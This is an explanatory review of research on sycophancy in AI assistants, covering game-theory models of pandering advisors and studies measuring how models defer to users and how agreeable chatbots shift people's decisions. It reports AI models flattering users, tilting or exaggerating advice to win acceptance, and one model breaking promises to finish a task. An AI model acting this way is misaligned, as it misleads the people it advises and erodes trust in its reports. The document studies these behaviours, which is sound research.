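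Chung and Harbaugh's game can also describe an assistant advising a programmer on two fixes for a bug, a patch and a rewrite. Only one of them works, and each is equally likely to be the one. The patch is worth 1 to the programmer if it works, and the rewrite is worth 0.8. As before, in equilibrium the assistant recommends the patch in a quarter of the cases where the rewrite is the fix that works.

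Programmers who trusted the assistant would accept every patch but only 80% of rewrites, so a company that trained heavily on their records would get an assistant that always recommends the patch. Programmers would then find that the patch works only half the time, and would accept it half the time. If they still trusted the occasional recommendation of a rewrite, the new records would show rewrites accepted more often than patches, and the next version of the assistant might recommend rewrites too often. Successive rounds of training might never reach the point that economists study, where advice and suspicion have adjusted to each other.

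In Che and colleagues' model, everyone starts with the same known beliefs about the options, so all advice shifts in one direction. An AI assistant instead leans toward what each user believes, so it can give two programmers with opposite hunches opposite answers about the same bug.

Even if the model were adapted to treat each programmer's hunch as her own prior, pandering and sycophancy would still differ. In the earlier example, the rewrite is worth 1 or 7, the patch 4 or 6, and the outside option 5.2. The programmer leans toward the patch, which has the higher average value. A sycophantic assistant would tilt toward the patch too, but a pandering one would tilt toward the rewrite, because she would more readily accept a rewrite on the assistant's recommendation. The pandering assistant would therefore get an excellent score on a test that measures movement toward the user's stated view,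 since it tilts away from that view.

The difference also gives the user a remedy the dean lacked. The programmer can describe the bug without saying what she suspects. The department knows the dean has read the publication list, so she can't credibly claim to disregard it.

### Would it help to let the assistant decide?

In Che and colleagues' model, the decision-maker usually does better by letting the advisor choose, because the advisor then doesn't have to worry about being refused. The argument assumes that the advisor cares which option is better, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that gains only when its recommendation is accepted.

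In the example with a patch worth 1 and a rewrite worth 0.8, the programmer averages 0.82 in equilibrium if she listens to the assistant and then decides. If she lets it apply a fix without asking her, every fix counts as accepted, so its acceptance rate no longer gives it a reason to pick the right one. She would average 0.90 if it still picked the right one, but only 0.50 if it always applied the patch.

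Rewarding the assistant for fixes that work would bring its interests closer to the programmer's and strengthen the case for delegation. But she would then depend on the grader. The late o3 version that broke its promises did so to complete a task, and delegating the choice would not remove that incentive. Tests also miss things, so a fix that passes may not be the one she would want.

Delegation also has to be binding. If the user can later undo the assistant's change, and the company counts that as a rejection, the assistant still gains by choosing what she is likely to keep.

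### Separating sycophancy from reasonable deference

A user's opinion can be good evidence, so an assistant shouldn't ignore it. Suppose an assistant gives one of two possible causes of a bug a 70% chance, and then the programmer says the other is the cause. If programmers like her are right 75% of the time, the assistant's estimate should fall to 44%, and it should change its answer. If they are right only 55% of the time, its estimate should fall to 66%, and it should keep its answer. A count of changed answers wouldn't show whether a change was justified.

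In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) check a model against its own earlier statements. They ask it how likely an outcome is, such as a negotiation ending in a deal, and how likely some evidence is if the outcome does or doesn't happen. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate from these answers how likely the outcome should be given the evidence. If a deal has a 50% chance, and a friendly remark has a 60% chance when a deal follows and a 30% chance when it doesn't, a deal should be 67% likely after such a remark. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for moral judgments.

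To isolate the user's influence, the researchers asked for the posterior with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. They tested small and medium-sized models on forecasts about conversations, moral judgments, and judgments of what different cultures find acceptable. The next table shows how some of the average shifts they found would change an estimate that started at 50%.

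| Model | After a third party's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 49% | 76% |
| The same Llama model after training on consistent answers | 66% | 68% |

GPT-4o-mini moved toward an opinion mainly because someone held it, and moved only slightly more when that person was the user. The Llama model responded almost entirely to the user's opinion. Training the Llama model on answers consistent with its own stated probabilities removed most of the difference between its responses to users and to strangers, but the trained model also gave a stranger's opinion far more weight than before.

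Sycophancy sometimes brought models closer to their own Bayesian posterior. The user's opinion reduced a model's error when the model hadn't moved far enough, but generally increased it when the model had already moved too far. Atwell and colleagues don't count the improvement as better reasoning, because an unsupported opinion would have had the same effect. They also expect their control, a third party's opinion, to hint at what the user thinks, so comparing the two may understate sycophancy.

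In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure what models' ordinary answers convey instead of asking the models for probabilities. They define pandering as sycophancy about factual claims, whether or not the model fears refusal or knows better. They chose 349 claims, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers noticeably more anxious, and had language models write 32 prompts about each, ranging from skeptical to credulous. They avoided prompts that offered new evidence.

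For each prompt and each answer, two other models then estimated what a neutral gambler who spoke that way would pay for a bet that returned $1 if the claim was true. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line relating the user's apparent belief to the belief the answer conveyed, both in log odds. The Pander Score is the average slope times 100.

The researchers tested 18 models from eight developers. The table gives results for six of the developers' flagships as of August 2026. In the instruction prompts, the user assigns a task that takes the claim for granted.

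| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | +28 | +70 |

If a model would otherwise convey 50% confidence in a claim, a score of 28 means it conveys about 35% to a user who seems 10% sure and about 65% to a user who seems 90% sure. At a score of 70, it conveys 18% and 82%, close to what each user already believed.

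All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Going along with a premise can be appropriate, such as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so Botas and colleagues kept only prompts where the truth clearly mattered. In one, a doctor who has misread a patient's symptoms as harmless asks for a report recommending discharge. A good assistant could write the report and still flag the mistake.

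In a task like this, the doctor has already decided whether the patient should go home and wants help carrying out that decision. Economists would call it delegation only if the doctor let the assistant decide. The high scores therefore don't refute the case for delegation, but they are a reason not to assume that an assistant becomes more independent when given a task.

The models' rankings are more reliable than their scores. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, but the order of the models hardly changed. This gap is as large as many of the differences between flagship models. The test also covers only single exchanges in English.

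A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model resists correction from any source. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers when a different answer came from the user, and when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. In half of the questions, the suggestion corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the trustworthy source 98% of the time. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected correct answers from trustworthy sources.

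Instructions to be less sycophantic had the same side effect, even though they mentioned only the user. The more they reduced deference to users, the more they reduced deference to reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 among the frontier models. In openly available models, the researchers also switched off a tiny set of internal weights that supported sycophancy. This left most other abilities intact but made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A useful test of sycophancy must therefore include cases where the model should change its answer.

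All four frontier models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But when the user and a more trustworthy source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often, whereas an assistant seeking only the user's approval would favor the user.

### Language models as biased advisors

Unlike these measures, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the assistant an interest of its own. It has language models play the advisor in Crawford and Sobel's game. A model sees a number between 0 and 1, sends a message about it, and gets the highest payoff if the decision-maker overestimates the number by a fixed amount, called the bias.

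In theory, an advisor with a bias of 0.12 can credibly say only whether the number is above or below 0.26. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using nearly 40,000 messages. They scored how much the messages revealed from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They excluded Llama 3.3 from the averages because it often ignored the required format.

| Advisor's bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
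|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, they would typically report 0.50 as 0.62. A decision-maker who understood this could subtract 0.12 and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gave the models no advantage. It would mislead anyone who took the message literally, so "truthful" in the title refers to how much the messages reveal, not whether they are accurate.

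Telling the models to maximize their own payoff hardly changed this. When the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium has, the models built for extended reasoning named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. The others almost never did. So some models could work out the strategic answer but didn't use it without a hint.

That makes it less likely that ordinary sycophancy comes from careful strategic reasoning about the listener. People playing such games in the lab also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. But the game has no outside option and doesn't ask for a recommendation, so the results don't show what the same models would do if an honest recommendation risked a refusal. Using a language model as the consultant in Chung and Harbaugh's game would test that directly.

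### Differences between topics and definitions

Celebi and colleagues tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions in 13 fields. They asked each question once neutrally and once with a wrong answer from a self-described expert, such as an experienced physician. GPT-5 adopted the wrong answer 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the smallest Qwen 2.5 model 94%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72% to 18%.

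On international law, the reported rate of giving in to the expert was 94%, even though accuracy without the expert was 85%. On elementary mathematics, the rate was 43%. These figures can't describe models like GPT-5, which rarely gave in on any subject. A model that is right 85% of the time on law should switch to a lawyer's answer only if such experts are right more than 85% of the time, assuming the expert's errors and the model's are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. The benchmark doesn't show how often such experts are right in general, and every expert in it gives a wrong answer.

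Benchmarks can also disagree because they measure different behaviors. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemini as an example. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give up correct facts under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on a benchmark of whether they validate people who ask for personal advice.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. Forty-four papers covered models that openly accept a user's factual error. Only one covered models that subtly defer to a user's supposed ability, for instance by holding the user's work to a lower standard.

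In a survey of 106 experts, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. Most also agreed that favoring the user's position is sycophantic, even if the model does it only by selecting evidence. They were divided about softened criticism and a reassuring tone. Most considered outright flattery sycophantic, but they often didn't say the same of a gentle tone that spared the user the same criticism. This distinction matters for the coding assistant, because it may explain more kindly why the programmer is wrong without changing its recommendation.

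*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy in the research it reviews, none of which measures how people perceive it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* measures this perception. People disliked fawning but associated an assistant's excitement with good qualities. Excitement also rose when the researchers told models to be sycophantic, so user ratings could reward part of what the scale counts as sycophancy.

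Despite these incentives, assistants don't seem to be growing steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 models from 17 companies on the same 60 opening messages, each with a stated leaning, and found no upward trend over time in how much the first replies favored the user's side.

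## What agreeable AI advice does to people's decisions

Sycophancy benchmarks measure what AI assistants say, but users may not act on it. Clients in Chung and Harbaugh's laboratory discounted advice they had reason to doubt, and users of AI assistants might too. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann found that an agreeable chatbot brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. Other researchers found that agreeable chatbots made people surer of themselves, less willing to apologize and worse at noticing mistakes. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams compared their chatbots with different things.

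### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30 that behavioral economists had used before. The decisions included how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, and how much tax someone owed. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer.

Before getting any advice, participants said which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger little or sending a substantial amount. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chatbot, talk for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot that resembled ChatGPT, or talk to a more sycophantic version. The sycophantic version differed only in having an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The opening message, which participants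 could edit, stated which way they leaned.

A separate language model counted the arguments in each conversation. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments in a conversation supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

Without a chatbot, participants who leaned toward a higher number chose about 1.03 standard deviations more than those who leaned toward a lower one. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth, and both groups moved by similar amounts. The next table shows each chatbot's effect compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

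| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' confidence that the higher choice was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, in the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on the gap in choices, but it made participants more confident in the direction they already leaned. Its apparent effect on errors shrinks to 0.04 and is no longer statistically significant once differences between participants and tasks are adjusted for, while the ordinary chatbot's effect on errors remains.

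The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten. It widened the gap with marginal significance in one task, where participants said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, one such result could easily occur by chance.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. Participants became more accurate in the tasks with a correct answer. In the other 23 tasks, the gap might have narrowed because participants noticed something they had overlooked, or because the chatbot nudged everyone toward the same middling choice. The increase in certainty that Conlon and Schwardmann point out, with participants surer they had chosen well, is consistent with learning something useful but is weak evidence of it, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even further while conveying fewer facts.

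### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82% expected it to push the two groups further apart, and only 10% expected it to narrow the gap by at least as much as it did.

The forecasts used a slightly different measure, with confidence instead of choices for three yes-or-no tasks. The gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations on that measure. The experts also answered questions about sycophancy before questions about its effects, which may have led them to overestimate those effects.

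Nearly three-quarters of the experts who predicted a narrower gap thought that a more sycophantic chatbot would narrow it even more, perhaps because they expected obvious flattery to make people reconsider, but the experiment showed the opposite.

### Subtracting the sycophancy you expect

A chatbot that mostly argues for people's existing leanings can still pull them away from those views. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a short model in which users know roughly how sycophantic the AI is and correct for it.

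Two users are each trying to estimate the best choice. One starts at +1 and the other at −1, so the initial gap, Δμ, is 2. The AI has its own imperfect estimate, but shifts what it tells each user by an amount β in the direction that user leans. Each user subtracts β̂, the amount of sycophancy she expects. She then gives the corrected message a weight of w and her initial opinion a weight of 1 − w. Advice therefore changes the gap by

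w[2(β − β̂) − Δμ].

Both users move toward the same estimate, which narrows the gap between them by w·Δμ. Any sycophancy beyond what they expect pushes each user away from the other by w(β − β̂), which widens the gap by 2w(β − β̂).

Let w be 0.4, and suppose that the AI's own estimate is 0 and that both users expect a sycophancy of 1.

| Actual sycophancy β | Messages to the two users | Messages after the users subtract 1 | Final choices | Gap |
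|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, as expected | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 | +0.6 and −0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | +1.5 and −1.5 | +0.5 and −0.5 | +0.8 and −0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | +2.5 and −2.5 | +1.5 and −1.5 | +1.2 and −1.2 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the AI repeats each user's opinion back to her, but she still moves toward the middle because she knows it would have said something stronger if it really agreed with her. With a sycophancy of 1.5, the gap between users' opinions still narrows, but by half as much. The gap widens only when sycophancy exceeds what users expect by more than 1, which is half the initial gap.

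The level of sycophancy doesn't matter in this model if users expect it. If the AI's sycophancy were 5 and both users expected 5, the gap would still be 1.2. But unpredictable sycophancy makes the advice less useful. The weight w is the variance of the user's initial belief divided by the sum of the variances of that belief, the AI's error and its sycophancy. If these variances are 2, 2 and 1, w is 0.4. If the AI were equally sycophantic every time, w would rise to 0.5 and the gap would narrow to 1.0.

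Naive users underestimate how sycophantic the AI is. Suppose both users expect no sycophancy. If the AI's actual sycophancy, β, is 1, they mistake the AI's repetition of their opinions for independent confirmation, and the gap between them stays at 2. If β is 1.5, the gap widens to 2.4. It would have narrowed to 1.6 if they had expected a sycophancy of 1.

The model can reproduce the experiment's two main results, but this doesn't test the model, because two unknown quantities can easily fit two results. If participants correctly anticipated how sycophantic the ordinary chatbot was, the fit implies that they gave its advice a weight of about 0.21 and that the other chatbot's sycophancy exceeded their expectations by about 0.44 standard deviations. This is just below the 0.51 at which the gap would start to widen.

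A better test compares regular users of AI with occasional ones. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, and by 0.10 among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that occasional users are more naive. But occasional users found the chats 0.43 standard deviations less useful, so they may have given the advice less weight.

The more sycophantic chatbot changed the gap by about −0.03 for both occasional and regular users. If occasional users were more naive but gave the advice as much weight as regular users did, the chatbot should have widened their gap relative to regular users' gap. The result fits the idea that occasional users gave the advice less weight, though the margins of error are wide.

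### Does praise help people accept criticism?

People might be more willing to listen to an objection if the chatbot first says something supportive. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether opposing arguments narrowed the gap more in conversations that also contained more supporting arguments.

They found no sign of this. In conversations with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.24 standard deviations narrower for each additional opposing argument and about 0.32 wider for each additional supporting one. An extra supporting argument changed the effect of an opposing one by only 0.003 (standard error 0.029). Supporting arguments didn't make facts more persuasive either.

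These are only correlations. A participant who argues hard for her leaning probably draws more supporting arguments out of the chatbot, and she may have been less likely to change her mind anyway. The test also provides little evidence about tone, because it counts arguments, so a harsh chatbot might still put people off.

The content of the conversation seems to have mattered more than its style. The gap narrowed more when the ordinary chatbot gave more checkable facts or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. Which arguments the chatbot gave predicted participants' choices better than how much it flattered them. Neither longer chats nor chats in which the chatbot asked more questions narrowed the gap more, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain the result.

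### When the chatbot says you were right

People also ask AI assistants about quarrels, usually describing only their own side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such quarrels, with 2,405 American participants.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's behavior or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing.

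In the imagined conflicts, participants who read an endorsement rated themselves 1.5 to 2.0 points more in the right than those who read disapproval, and 1.0 to 1.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were smaller in the live chats, at 1.0 point for being in the right and 0.5 for repair, perhaps because people are harder to sway about events they lived through. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 50% of their messages to the other person after an endorsement, compared with 75% after disapproval.

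In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsements influenced them just as much. Their general distrust of AI didn't lead them to correct for sycophancy, which would have required realizing that the reply was biased in their favor. Participants often called the sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair", and the effects were stronger among those who saw the adviser as more objective. The participants resemble the naive users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model.

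The experiments didn't include a group that received no advice. They also didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The results therefore don't show whether endorsement made participants more self-righteous than they already were, disapproval made them less so, or both.

### Evidence chosen to fit a hunch

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false if it shows them only evidence that fits what they already think. Batista and Griffiths demonstrated this with a number puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026).

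The 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

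| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Give sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Give sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot had much the same effect when it chose its own sequences as when it had instructions to confirm every guess. A fifth version had instructions to praise participants enthusiastically, but none about which sequences to give. With that version, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone didn't seem to make people less likely to find it. More people dropped out before the final rating in the random-sequence group (16%) than in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed (2%), but this can't plausibly explain a 66-point difference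 in confidence.

Batista and Griffiths show that even perfectly logical users would make this mistake if they thought the chatbot chose its sequences impartially. Suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sequences, and the broad rule allows those 10 and 990 others. Each of 100 users thinks the narrow rule is 60% likely. Sixty state the narrow rule as their guess, and the other 40 state the broad rule. The chatbot then gives each user a random sequence that fits their guess.

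A sequence such as 8-10-12, if chosen impartially, would be 100 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the 60 users become more than 99% sure of the narrow rule. Nearly all of the other 40 see a sequence that the narrow rule forbids and become certain of the broad one. The average probability that the 100 users give the narrow rule is still 60%, so as a group they have learned nothing, but almost all of them are now certain or nearly certain. If the broad rule is true, impartial examples would have led nearly all of them to it.

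A user who knew how the chatbot chose its sequences would learn nothing from 8-10-12, because she would expect a sequence like it whichever rule was true. She would avoid false confidence but still wouldn't find the rule. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, by contrast, the AI shifts a number and the user can shift it back. She can't make that correction for evidence the AI never showed her. In their experiment, the ordinary chatbot did mention opposing arguments, which may be one reason its advice was still useful.

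### Can agreement spiral into delusion?

A user who becomes more confident may ask bolder questions, get more agreement and become more confident still. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). Their simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule, but she can still become dangerously confident in an outlandish idea over a long conversation. The researchers found that sycophancy contributes to these spirals.

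Preventing the chatbot from making false claims didn't eliminate the spirals, and neither did telling users that it might be sycophantic. The number puzzle shows why preventing false claims isn't enough. The sequence 8-10-12 fits the rule, but it still misleads someone who doesn't know why the chatbot chose it.

Warnings can still help if they are precise enough. Suppose a user starts out thinking a false idea is 50% likely, and knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies. By the rules of probability, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of the idea is at most 1 in 99, however long she talks to the chatbot. But a general warning doesn't include that information. And if a billion people use chatbots, many could become nearly certain of false ideas even if this happens rarely.

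Evidence from real conversations is harder to interpret. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, reports that Moore and colleagues found conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. The endorsements may have kept people talking, but people with stronger delusions may also talk for longer and draw out more endorsements.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

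The studies compared sycophantic advice with different alternatives. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. If they had not included a group with no chatbot, they would have concluded that sycophancy widens the gap between people. The ordinary chatbot, like a pandering advisor, could be better than no advice but worse than a franker chatbot.

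Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and Batista and Griffiths compared confirming examples with random or contradictory ones. Neither team had a group that decided without AI, so their results show what users lose by not having a more candid assistant. That loss is a realistic concern because the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

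Research on political opinions has found the same pattern. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, using four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, and participants rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments. The shifts came from chatbots the researchers had explicitly made sycophantic or anti-sycophantic.

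Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured choices, while the other teams measured beliefs, confidence and intentions. The results conflict less on confidence, because the more sycophantic chatbot also made Conlon and Schwardmann's participants more confident in the option they already leaned towards.

The effect of a chatbot's advice may also depend on the subject. A chatbot can explain tax brackets to someone who doesn't understand them, but it has only the user's account of a quarrel, so it has less useful information to offset its sycophancy. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations in moral and social tasks and by 0.16 in the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

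Users may also expect more sycophancy on some subjects than on others. Someone who regularly asks ChatGPT about investments may have noticed that it tends to support her plans, yet still believe it when it says she treated her sister fairly. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't ask participants how much sycophancy they expected. Researchers could test their model more directly by asking this before the chat, then checking whether participants who expected less sycophancy moved further toward what they already favored.

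Most of these conversations were also short. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment exchanged about nine messages with the chatbot per decision, and those in the number puzzle received sequences over only three rounds. Experiments with such short conversations can't rule out the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

Longer use may have effects that don't appear in a single chat. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They found that sycophantic AI provided emotional support immediately, but over time it changed how users approached their closest relationships, and dealing with other people came to feel harder and less rewarding.

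### Do users want more sycophancy?

If people prefer sycophantic assistants, companies have a reason to supply them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In two of the experiments, participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that Rathje and colleagues found people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots more, mainly because of the validation.

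Conlon and Schwardmann's participants didn't want additional sycophancy. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot less than a tenth of a point lower than the ordinary one for usefulness and enjoyment, on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more sycophantic chatbot again, although this result was only marginally significant. They had a reason to answer honestly because there was a small chance that their answer would determine which chatbot they got later.

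These findings are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues offered approval or disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered approval or stronger approval. People may like roughly the amount of sycophancy that assistants already provide. All 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot in their experiment. Companies therefore have little reason to make assistants much more sycophantic, but a company that made its assistant franker might lose users.

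Users also care about things other than sycophancy. Participants were more interested in talking to a chatbot about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less interested in those that involved moral questions. They were also 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o, a much larger difference than extra sycophancy made.

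## Adjusting recommendations on purpose for people who do not always follow them

An advisor with no interest of its own may also have good reason not to recommend the best option, because people follow advice only part of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, worked out what such an advisor should recommend when one decision affects the next. In their model,

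what the person does = θ · recommendation + (1 − θ) · habit.

At each step, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, called the adherence level, and otherwise does what she has always done. The advisor knows θ and her habit, and wants only the best result for her. The model does not specify why she deviates.

### A good plan, half followed

Suppose hospital software advises a doctor who habitually prescribes an old drug, which gives her patients 10 good months on average. A new drug would give them 14 months if she ordered a blood test after the first few weeks and corrected the dose, but she isn't in the habit of doing that. Without the correction, the new drug gives only 2 months. Adjusting the dose of the old drug would give 11 months and require no follow-up.

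The ideal plan is the new drug with the blood test. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, half of her patients get the old drug and 10 months. A quarter get the new drug with the test and 14 months, and a quarter get the new drug without it and 2 months. The average is 9 months, which is worse than if the software had recommended nothing. Recommending the adjusted dose instead gives an average of 10.5 months.

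| Adherence level θ | Habit | Recommend the new drug and the test | Recommend the adjusted dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 8.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 9.00 | 10.50 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10.75 | 10.75 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 14.00 | 11.00 |

The harm comes from following only parts of the plan. If the doctor followed the whole plan for half of her patients and ignored it for the rest, the two groups together would average 12 months, and the software should recommend the ideal plan. It should also recommend the best option when no decision affects another and she is equally likely to follow any recommendation, because when she refuses, she just does what she would usually do.

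Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, recommending the ideal plan can do worse than the habit by an arbitrarily large amount.

### The best adjustment can move away from the habit

The adjusted dose falls between the ideal plan and what the doctor usually does. But the best recommendation can be further from what the doctor usually does than the ideal plan is.

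Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of showing a warning light next week. A repair costs $400 whenever it is done, and ignoring the light leads to a breakdown costing $2,000. The operator habitually repairs nothing. The ideal plan is to wait this week and repair the machine only if the light comes on, which costs $200 on average.

If the operator follows advice half the time, recommending this plan costs $600 on average, because he ignores half of the warning lights. Recommending a repair now, and again next week if he skipped it and the light comes on, costs $500. So the software should tell him to repair the machine this week, because he may not listen next week, even though the ideal plan and his habit both involve waiting. In this example, that is the best advice whenever he follows recommendations less than 75% of the time.

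Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the ideal plan is the best recommendation once adherence is high enough, and that below that level the best recommendation changes in jumps. If the habit is the best recommendation at some adherence level, it is also the best at every lower level. They don't prove that adjustments move toward the habit.

They add that the habit is always the best recommendation when adherence is close enough to zero. This is true in their example, where no single departure from the habit helps, but not in general. If the operator followed advice only 1% of the time, recommending repairs would lower his average cost from $1,000 to about $986.

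They also prove that an advisor who adjusts optimally never does worse than the habit, and that higher adherence never makes that advisor's results worse. Without the adjustment, higher adherence can hurt. In the doctor's case, her patients would lose 1.3 months on average if adherence rose from zero to one-third and the advisor recommended the ideal plan. An advisor who knows only a range for the adherence level, and wants to guard against the worst case, should plan for the lowest level in that range.

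In simulations of a machine that wears out, recommendations that ignored how often the operator followed them lost up to 13% of the achievable return when the operator's habit was never to repair the machine. In a simplified medical example, the loss reached 6.5% when the doctor's habit was always to give a low dose, but was close to zero when her habit was always to give a high one. The loss therefore depends as much on people's habits as on how often they follow advice.

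### People who meet the advisor halfway

Some people neither follow advice nor ignore it but move part of the way. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, show that an advisor should then overshoot. Take the homeowner who expects a renovation to cost $50,000, and suppose an independent surveyor thinks it will cost $60,000. If she gives his figure and her own equal weight, an honest estimate brings her only to $55,000. To bring her to $60,000, he has to say $70,000. The general rule is

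recommendation = target + (target − her initial estimate) / r,

where r is the weight she gives the advice relative to her own estimate.

Liu and Sinchaisri are mainly interested in what happens when she may also ask a personal AI assistant. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she does, that the assistant repeats her own figure, and that she would give all three figures equal weight. By their formula, the surveyor should then say about $73,000, so an agreeable assistant would make a well-meaning advisor exaggerate more.

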